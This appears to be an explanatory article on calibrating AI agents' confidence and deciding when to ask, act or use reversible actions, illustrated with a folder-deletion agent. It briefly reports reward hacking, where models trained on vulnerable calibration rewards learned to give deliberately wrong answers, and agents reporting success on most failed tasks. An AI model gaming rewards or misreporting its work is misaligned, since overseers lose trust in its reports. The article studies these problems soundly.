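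In the folder example, 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%. The same temperature turns 99% into 85% and 60% into 54%. Platt scaling with w = 1 and b = −1.35 also turns 90% into 70%, but it turns 99% into 96% and 50% into 21%. Data from a single confidence level can't show which correction is right, so the past cases have to cover the whole range of confidence levels.

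*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses Platt scaling to correct phrases such as "probably". The system estimates how confident an answer would sound to a reader, rescales that estimate, and has a model rewrite the answer with a hedge that fits. The paper also tests temperature scaling and two more flexible methods. *Histogram binning* replaces each estimate with the share of right answers in its bin, and *isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling improved calibration most consistently across tests on five open models and three question sets.

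Temperature scaling never changes the order of the guesses, and neither does Platt scaling if w is positive. An agent that states 90% for every folder will state 70% for every folder after the correction. That raises its average utility from 0.40 to 0.70, but the agent still can't tell the clear cases from the doubtful ones. The correction's accuracy also depends on the sample. If 70 of 100 past guesses were right, the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, and it may differ for new kinds of task.

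### Training for accurate confidence

Changing the model itself can improve both ranking and calibration. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score, so the model scores best when it states the confidence closest to its real chance of being right. Most other recent methods change the rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize wild guesses or depend on the model's stated confidence.

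Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from that reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.45 if it states 90%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

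Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, one or both of the relevant paragraphs were removed so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table shows accuracy and ECE on similar questions, and their averages across six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
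|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, and the Brier penalty made it much better. But an average gap of 21 points still remained on those questions, about as large as the gap between 90% and 70% that makes the folder agent delete when it should ask.

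The choice of penalty matters because a model can earn a good calibration score by being wrong on purpose. If it gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence, it scores a perfect 0 under the Brier penalty alone, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70%, scores −0.21 on average. Adding a reward of 1 for right answers fixes this, because an honest answer with probability p of being right then scores p² on average, which is never below 0. The same reward isn't enough with a logarithmic penalty, where an answer stated with confidence q scores 1 + ln q if right and ln(1 − q) if wrong. A deliberate mistake then scores higher than an honest answer whenever the honest answer's chance of being right is below about 65%.

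*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which rewards are immune to this trick. In its experiments, models trained with vulnerable rewards learned to sacrifice some questions, while the immune rewards resisted this.

They also connect these rewards to abstaining. In a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. If an agent plays this quiz once for every t between 0 and 1, and answers whenever t is below its stated confidence c, its total score is c if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. This total is one of the immune rewards, so training on it amounts to practising for every level of stakes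 at once.

That reward also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% loses 0.13 and stating 50% loses 0.05, whereas the Brier penalty is 0.04 in either case. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to learn the bias built into their reward. The decision rule already accounts for the stakes, so an agent that was also biased toward caution would ask more often than it should, even if it could delete files.

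More recent methods refine the same idea. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewards the part of the output with the reasoning and answer separately from the part with the confidence, with the aim of improving calibration without losing accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence expressed in the model's reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) applies calibration-aware training to choices from a fixed list, which is closer to the folder agent's situation.

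### Announcing a payoff for abstaining

Someone who only has access to a finished model can't retrain it, but they can put the scoring rule in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer was worth +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. If p is the model's confidence that its answer is right, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is greater than 0.4 only when p is above 70%. The folder agent with a backup faces the same kind of choice, with a threshold of 85%.

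The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it would have been wrong. They compared the method with a simple alternative that keeps the same share of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

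| Model | Wrong answers, plain question | Share answered with I-CALM | Wrong among those | Wrong with the simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The models mostly chose well which answers to withhold. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. But if every answer the models gave had at least a 70% chance of being right, no more than about 30% would have been wrong, and all three models had a higher error rate than that. The simple alternative worked better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini, so the prompt is not always worth using.

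The models also didn't weigh the payoffs correctly when deciding whether to answer. Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the same increase as losing the backup causes in the folder example. Answering then made sense only above 99.4% confidence, yet the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the payoff for abstaining to 40, abstaining was always the better choice, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. It seems safer to have the model report its confidence and let ordinary code compare that figure with the threshold.

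### Predicting what people will do

Most of this evidence concerns trivia and mathematics, but *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about people. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site where readers can like or dislike one another's comments. A model saw between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and predicted the next one, and its confidence was the token probability of its choice. The baseline predicted each reaction from the share of likes in the reader's history, ignoring what the comments said.

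| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past share of likes | 59.0% | 6.4 | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 16.5 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 20.0 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.9 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.6 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

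Before fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated, because its confidence rose more than its accuracy. Both did worse than the baseline. Always predicting a like would also have beaten them, since 61% of all reactions were likes. A longer history made the 8B model more accurate but less confident. This narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model, but more evidence about a reader should normally justify more confidence.

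Fine-tuning on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 other readers fixed most of this. Accuracy and confidence then rose together as the history grew, and the smaller model was almost as well calibrated as the larger one. The improvement carried over to readers who were not in the training data, which is encouraging for an assistant that meets new users. But those readers were doing the same task on the same site, and both models are small and from one family. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 68.7% accuracy without fine-tuning, but Google doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to check its calibration.

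*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows how little a model's stated confidence can respond to the task. Ravikumar gave four models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the 30 most recent choices of about 300 users in each of three catalogues: films from MovieLens, toys from Amazon and local businesses from Yelp. Each model recommended ten items per user and rated its confidence in them from 0 to 100. The audit counted a recommendation as accurate if the item existed in the catalogue, so it doesn't show whether users would have liked the item.

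Across the twelve pairs of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while accuracy ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident about the films they recommended, nearly all of which existed, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points. Each model's confidence was roughly the same across catalogues, so whether it was too high or too low depended mostly on the catalogue. Dropping the least confident recommendations reduced the share of invented items by at most 1.65 points and sometimes increased it.

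The toy figures are approximate, because another model judged whether each title matched a real product, and it disagreed with a human on about 22% of the toys in a sample. That error is too small to explain a swing of 60 points. Ravikumar's explanation is that the models rated how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed. If that is right, the folder agent could make the same mistake when its prompt only asks "how sure are you?", since it might report its confidence that the command will run. Naming the event in the prompt ("how likely is it that this user wants the files gone for good?") should help, but the result needs checking. When Ravikumar mentioned the catalogue in the prompt for Yelp, both models became more accurate, but Llama's confidence rose from 75% to 86% while Claude's fell from 67% to 53%.

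### Why preferences are harder to calibrate than facts

All of these corrections need cases in which someone knows the right answer. Trivia questions have answer keys, but errors in a key can distort the results. Meyer and colleagues found that their key had marked several right answers wrong, and correcting it raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. There is no answer key for what users wanted, so an agent usually learns that it guessed wrong only if the user complains. Suppose an agent deletes one folder for each of 100 users, with 90% confidence each time, and 30 of them would have preferred an archive. If only 10 of those users notice and object, the agent will record 90 successes and appear perfectly calibrated, although it was right only 70 times.

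Even a complete log would record only what people did. Schwager and colleagues argue that an observed choice is one of several the person could plausibly have made, so the same reader might like a comment one day and ignore a similar one the next. Even the best possible predictor would therefore sometimes be wrong, and its confidence should reflect that. Preferences also change, so a correction based on old cases may not fit new ones.

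An agent can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about individuals. Suppose it states 70% confidence for everyone, but is right 95% of the time for half of its users and 45% for the other half. Its ECE is zero. With a backup, it asks everyone, which is worth 0.7 each time. It would have done better to delete for the first group, which was worth 0.90, and archive for the second, which was worth 0.775. The error of 0.6 points in the Luxembourgish study is an average over 783 readers, so it could hide differences of this kind.

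Checking an agent's confidence separately for each user takes more data than most users provide. Half of the readers in that study had 13 reactions or fewer. If an agent is right on 9 of 13 decisions, its true accuracy for that user could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 95%. Grouping similar users gives more data, but the agent then has to guess which users are similar.

A single score can also combine different kinds of knowledge about a user. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared two ways of remembering 50 fictional users. One trained a small add-on to the model on each user's history, and the other searched the history for relevant passages. The add-on was better at recalling facts from the history. But when a question concerned something the user had never mentioned, such as an allergy, the add-on detected this only 8.7% of the time, compared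 with 99.0% for the search. An instruction to flag things that had not come up raised the add-on's figure to 53.3%. An overall personalisation score would obscure this difference, and an agent that invents a fact about its user may then base its confidence on that fact. Because the users were fictional, the size of the gap may not carry over to real users.

An agent can collect better data by occasionally asking even when it is confident enough to act. When there is a backup, asking loses 0.1 if the agent's 90% confidence is correct, but gains 0.3 immediately if the true figure is 70%. The answers also include users who would never have complained.

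## Prediction sets that trigger a question

Like the corrections above, conformal prediction uses past cases in which someone knows what the user wanted. It combines them with the model's uncorrected probabilities to build a *prediction set*, a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the set holds a single option, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks the user. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onward.

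### From past cases to a threshold

Suppose the folder agent's developers have 19 past requests and know what each user wanted. For each request, they compute a score of one minus the probability the model gave to the option the user wanted. A high score means the model gave the right option a low probability.

They then sort the scores and pick one as the threshold. To find its position, they add one to the number of cases, multiply by the target and round up. With 19 cases and a 90% target, this gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the agent keeps every option for a new request that has a score of 0.75 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

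| Option | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Archive | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Hand over to a colleague | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |

Two options remain, so the agent asks whether to delete or archive.

The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest and passing the threshold. This argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but it works even if the model is inaccurate. If a model is often confidently wrong, the right options get high scores in the past cases, which raises the threshold, so the agent keeps more options and asks more often.

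A 90% target needs at least 9 past cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The 90% is an average over the different sets of past cases the developers might have collected. With 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold they get covers fewer than 80% of future requests. With 400, the coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%.

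### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. When someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the options, labelled A to E, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score. If the prediction set contains more than one option, a person chooses from it.

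The researchers calibrated the system on 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to a target. They tuned that target so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often, then compared how often each one asked. In one task a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a simulated person's tastes, and in the other a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

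| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked fewer questions than the simpler rule, but in the food task it still asked at least once in 92% of trials. Its guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry the plan out.

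Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM 2-L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The planner still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks instead of 67%. A poor model therefore takes up more of the user's attention, even when the success rate stays the same.

If each of a plan's five steps has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each past plan by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. A threshold that admits the correct action at that step also admits it at every other step, so the guarantee covers the entire plan.

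Many of KnowNo's questions were unnecessary. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) aims to reduce them by having the model reason about the ambiguity first. People marked the valid options in 400 example tasks, and a model wrote an explanation of why those options were valid. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons about its own options in the same way. It then either builds a conformal set from the resulting probabilities or picks the answer directly.

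The test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that included hazards such as metal bowls and microwaves. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Method | Included what the user wanted | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal set | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
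| Introspective, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Reasoning first nearly eliminated the needless questions. The direct answer did even better on almost every measure, but it has no guarantee. Part of the difference in success is due to the target, since a method calibrated to 85% isn't designed to reach 96.5%. Liang and colleagues also point out that their conformal version treats the options as mutually exclusive, which is a poor fit for truly ambiguous requests. Both studies used models that are long out of date, so their rates of asking are weak evidence about current planners.

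### Fewer questions from newer methods

Later work has tried to shrink the sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) builds the conformal step into training. It adds a penalty when the set contains both the correct action and a strong alternative, but not when the correct action is missing, so the model first learns to include the correct action and then to exclude the alternatives.

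In the experiment, Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, learned to carry out instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" in a grid world with six possible actions. Before training, every prediction set contained all six actions, so the planner asked at every step. With a 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from teaching the model the task. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%, while both versions completed 98.7% of missions correctly with help. The advantage of the penalty shrank at stricter targets. At 96%, the planner asked at 13.3% of steps with the penalty and 14.4% without it.

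An agent can ask the model again instead of asking the user. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the prediction set, relabels the rest and repeats the question, on the expectation that a model does better with fewer choices. This may help when the answer follows from evidence the model already has, but not when only the user knows the answer.

A chatbot may need to ask several questions before a request is clear. *Conf-Gen* (2026) has a language model rate how ambiguous a request is, and the chatbot keeps asking questions until the rating passes a calibrated threshold. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the request is unambiguous by the time the chatbot answers. In a test on ClariQ, a dataset of questions and clarifications, raising that probability led to more questions. An unambiguous request can still get a wrong answer, so this guarantee is weaker than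 one about the answer itself.

### Where the guarantee stops

Like a calibration score, the 90% is an average, so the agent can do much worse for some users. Calibrating for each user separately runs into the same shortage of data as before. With 13 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score, so one odd choice would determine how often the agent asks that person.

The average also mixes requests where the agent asks with requests where it acts alone, so it can hide poor performance in the second group. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo's prediction sets included what the user wanted 84.5% of the time, almost exactly its target, but when the planner didn't ask, it was wrong or overconfident in 35.3% of cases. The second figure matters more to someone who relies on the agent to act unsupervised.

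It is possible to control errors among the unsupervised cases directly, but this has a price. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases an agent must hold back:

share held back ≥ (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

Suppose the folder agent guesses wrong on 30% of requests, and the developers want at most 10% errors among those it handles alone. Even if it could pick out its own mistakes perfectly, it would have to hold back at least 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of requests, which would leave about 8 errors among the remaining 78 in every 100. Real scores separate wrong guesses from right ones less well, so the agent would have to ask more often. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At targets of 20% errors or fewer, the best method could certify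 only 80 of them. The models were open, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger models would make fewer errors to begin with.

Like Bayes' rule, conformal prediction can't recover an option that nobody listed. KnowNo's fifth option lets the person name an action that the model missed. For open-ended requests, the list often comes from sampling the model several times, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that the finite number of samples complicates the method. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a model sometimes failed to choose the right option in any of 20 attempts with different prompts. Developers can give a case where the right option is missing the worst possible score, but with 19 past cases and a 90% target, two such cases make the threshold so loose that the agent asks every time.

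The guarantee also assumes that the user answers correctly, and it depends on how the developers collected their past cases. If they learned what users wanted only when the agent asked, their data contain only requests the agent was unsure about, and the threshold may not suit requests it was confident about.

Conditions can also change after calibration. Kotte tested 16 transfers from one dataset to another where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. A fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each outcome missed it just as often, but cut violations from 60% to 4% when conditions changed gradually. Wang and colleagues got better results when they moved their planner to a smaller grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars. It still completed 98.1% of 80 missions correctly and asked at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary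 fine-tuning. However, the types of mission were the same, and the theory didn't guarantee that result.

A developer who can measure the change may be able to correct for it. One method gives more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) instead trains a model to generate artificial cases for the conditions a vehicle or robot observes, such as traffic density, and calibrates on those cases with an allowance for the generator's errors. This is harder for an assistant because changes in what users want are less visible than traffic.

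### Giving worse errors more weight

Basic conformal prediction counts every missing option equally as an error, however serious the consequences. If the folder agent gives deletion 90% and archiving 10%, the threshold of 0.75 leaves only deletion in the set, and the agent deletes the folder whether or not there is a backup. The agent can also ask pointless questions, for example when the set contains two nearly identical hotels.

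*Conformal risk control* replaces the count of errors with a loss that can vary in size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting that satisfies this condition:

(total loss on the past cases + largest possible loss) / (number of past cases + 1) ≤ budget

The average loss on a new case then stays within the budget. The calculation includes the largest possible loss because the new case could be that bad. If the loss is 1 when the right option is missing and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 cases and a budget of 0.1, it allows one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

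For the folder agent, the setting is the confidence above which it deletes without asking. As before, a wrong deletion has a loss of 2 with a backup and 101 without one. Suppose the developers have 999 past cases of each kind and allow an average loss of 0.25.

| | With a backup | Without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong deletion | 2 | 101 |
| Total loss allowed on the past cases | 248 | 149 |
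| Wrong deletions allowed | 124 | 1 |
| Fewest past cases needed | 7 | 403 |

Without a backup, the agent has to set its cut-off so high that it would have wrongly deleted at most one of the 999 folders. The stakes now affect both when the agent asks and how much data it needs, since with fewer than 403 cases it would have to ask before every deletion, even if its record were perfect.

The method's main requirements are that the cases are exchangeable, the loss has an upper limit, and greater caution never increases the loss on any case. When these hold, the average loss can be close to the budget. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a model to miss an average of 10% of the pixels that showed polyps, and it missed 9.87%.

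When conditions change, the guarantee weakens more if the stakes are high. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit on the average loss rises by the sum of the differences between each past case's distribution and the new case's, multiplied by the largest possible loss. Each difference is a total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that gap is 0.01% for each of 999 past cases, the limit without a backup rises from 0.25 to about 10.3. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a disaster.

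*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to agents that operate a phone. One model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke. If the risk is below the calibrated threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, have the agent reconsider, or stop.

The user sets the harm budget. Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the phone carries out only a fifth of the proposed actions, a 1% budget allows up to 5% of the actions it carries out to be harmful.

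On 150 phone tasks designed to invite harm, CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the added safeguard. But CORA was much better at judging when to intervene, scoring 85.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed and needless interventions, compared with 44.2% for a general-purpose model checking AutoGLM's actions. CORA intervened needlessly 19.2% of the time on the harmful tasks and 0.4% on 150 harmless ones. People wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data, so the formal guarantee didn't cover this test.

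A budget for the whole action can also hide errors in its most dangerous part. Sending an email to the wrong person, for example, may matter far more than a clumsy sentence in its body. If one field in 20 is a recipient, an agent could get every recipient wrong and still have an error rate of 5% across all fields. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each kind of field its own threshold and budget. This method kept to the separate budgets more consistently than the alternatives tested, across six language models and two sets of tests in which hostile text tries to manipulate an agent. The folder agent would have a stricter budget for the path to delete than for the wording of its report to the user.

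The requirement that more caution never increases the loss may not hold once questions themselves add to the loss. Suppose each question adds 0.3 to the folder agent's loss. A higher cut-off prevents some wrong deletions, but it also adds questions about folders the agent would have handled correctly, which increases the loss in those cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their basic method can then exceed its loss budget by a wide margin.

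One repair replaces each loss with the highest value it reaches at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same change to the average loss, which gives a lower curve. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the second version stays within the budget as the number of cases grows without limit, but not for a fixed number. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case barely changes the result.

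The first repair doesn't help the folder agent. At the most cautious setting it asks about every folder, so every repaired loss is at least 0.3, and no setting can meet the budget of 0.25. The developers can instead leave the burden of questions out of the loss and limit only the harm from wrong deletions. The agent will then stay within that limit on average, but it may ask questions that bother the user more than the answers help.

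## Judging what a mistake would cost

In the folder example so far, the agent has known the loss from a wrong deletion, L, which is 1 with a backup and 100 without. A real agent has to estimate L, and a bad estimate can do as much harm as misplaced confidence. At 90% confidence, for example, the agent should delete the folder if L is below 3.5 and archive it if L is higher.

### Where the estimate comes from

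A designer can set a value in advance for how bad each kind of mistake is. This worked for LookOut, which only handled calendar entries. But a general agent might wrongly delete either temporary files that the computer can recreate in a minute or the only copy of someone's thesis, and no single value for a wrong deletion fits both.

The user knows more about what the files are worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty for a wrong action, but few people can say how many interruptions are as bad as one lost folder. A limit set in advance also covers only the dangers the user had in mind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. A user lets the model pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, and then the supplier's bank details change.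 OpenAI wants the model to stop, even though the amount is within the limit. The user's rule limited the size of a payment but not the risk that it would go to a fraudster.

Developers can also list the actions that need approval. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask. Such lists are predictable, but the consequences of an action often depend on more than its type. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that it isn't necessarily harmless, because it may call functions that do more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*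 (2026) found that a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions in agents' records.

The model's own judgement is the most flexible source. It can account for details such as contracts in the folder or auditors who will want the files next year. But if the model missed the message about the auditors, it will probably overestimate the chance that the user wants deletion and also underestimate the loss. A second model can catch some of these errors, though it may miss the same things as the first. One way to combine the sources is to have rules set a minimum level of caution that the model's judgement can raise but not lower.

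### What makes a mistake expensive

The stakes depend on how large the immediate loss is, whether anyone can undo the action, who bears the loss and how soon someone notices the mistake.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an action can be completely undone only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Removing a public message fails the last condition, because people may have read it. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from tools that change nothing to those with effects that nobody can reliably reverse. Of the 203 tools that changed something, they put 115 in the most severe class.

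These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated 67 of the others more severely. Some differences came from assumptions about who could restore the earlier state and whether outsiders might see the change. If people who helped define the classes find them hard to apply, an agent will probably make mistakes too.

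A mistake may harm people other than the user. Suppose the folder has a backup, but three colleagues also use it and each would lose as much as the user while the files are missing. L is then 4 instead of 1, so the agent should archive the folder. Asking the user would show what they want, but not necessarily whether the colleagues still need the files.

The time it takes to notice a mistake matters because many ways of undoing it expire. Suppose the system keeps the backup for 30 days, and there is a 5% chance that nobody misses the files before then. The average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the agent should archive even though a backup exists today. Deleting is better only if the chance of noticing too late is below about 2.5%.

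Agents often make mistakes harder to notice by reporting success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents designed to signal completion in simulated personal apps, 75.8% of failures came with that signal. Errors in software work are easier to catch because failing tests reveal many of them. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, when reasoning, software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of tasks because the tests caught the errors. No test fails when an agent wrongly deletes a folder, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs the files.

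### Using a reversible action instead of a question

If the folder has no backup, a reliable answer is worth 0.90 when the agent can only delete the folder or leave it alone, but 0.45 when it can also archive it. If the penalty for asking is 0.6, the agent should therefore ask when it can't archive the folder, and archive it when it can.

Asking becomes even less valuable when the reversible option is better. Let r be the value of archiving to a user who wanted deletion, which has been 0.5 so far. The user's answer is worth 0.9 × (1 − r). If the agent compresses the archive so that it takes up little space, r might rise to 0.8, and the answer would be worth only 0.18. If asking a question subtracts 0.3, it stops being worthwhile once r exceeds two-thirds. A developer can therefore reduce interruptions by improving the undo options, even if the agent gets no better at guessing what users want.

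Making a copy before an action can have the same effect, but restoring that copy may cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved version brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve the conflict when they overlapped. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later.

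Private copies also help with only some actions. In recordings of agents at work, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases of adding text to a file, of which only 15 met their conditions for a safe private copy. Allowing for such copies removed one of the 1,904 approval requests from the ordinary runs. An agent that mostly edits private files would benefit more.

### When the loss is uncertain

To maximise expected utility, the agent needs only the average loss, but a very unlikely disaster can account for most of that average. Suppose a wrong deletion nearly always loses 1, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the backup is corrupt and the loss is 10,000. The average loss is about 11, and 10 of that comes from the chance of a corrupt backup. At 90% confidence, deleting is worth about −0.2 and archiving is worth 0.55, so the agent should archive.

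If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 instead, the average loss is about 2 and deleting is worth 0.7, which is better than archiving. The decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is right, and an agent would need records of thousands of similar backups to tell. An agent that keeps imagining rarer and larger disasters could also find a reason to reject almost any action.

*Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, avoids these probabilities. Regret is the difference between the value of the chosen action and the value of the best action in hindsight. The rule picks the action with the smallest possible regret in the worst case. In the folder example, with a question costing 0.3, the regrets are:

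| Action | User wants deletion | User wants an archive | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, with a backup | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete, without a backup | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| Archive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent asks the user first, whether or not the folder has a backup. If asking would lower the payoff by 0.6, it archives the folder instead. It never deletes the folder without asking, because the rule gives an unlikely wish as much weight as a likely one. This is too cautious when the agent has good evidence of what the user wants. If it is 99.9% confident that the user wants the folder deleted and there is a backup, deleting is worth 0.998 and asking is worth 0.7.

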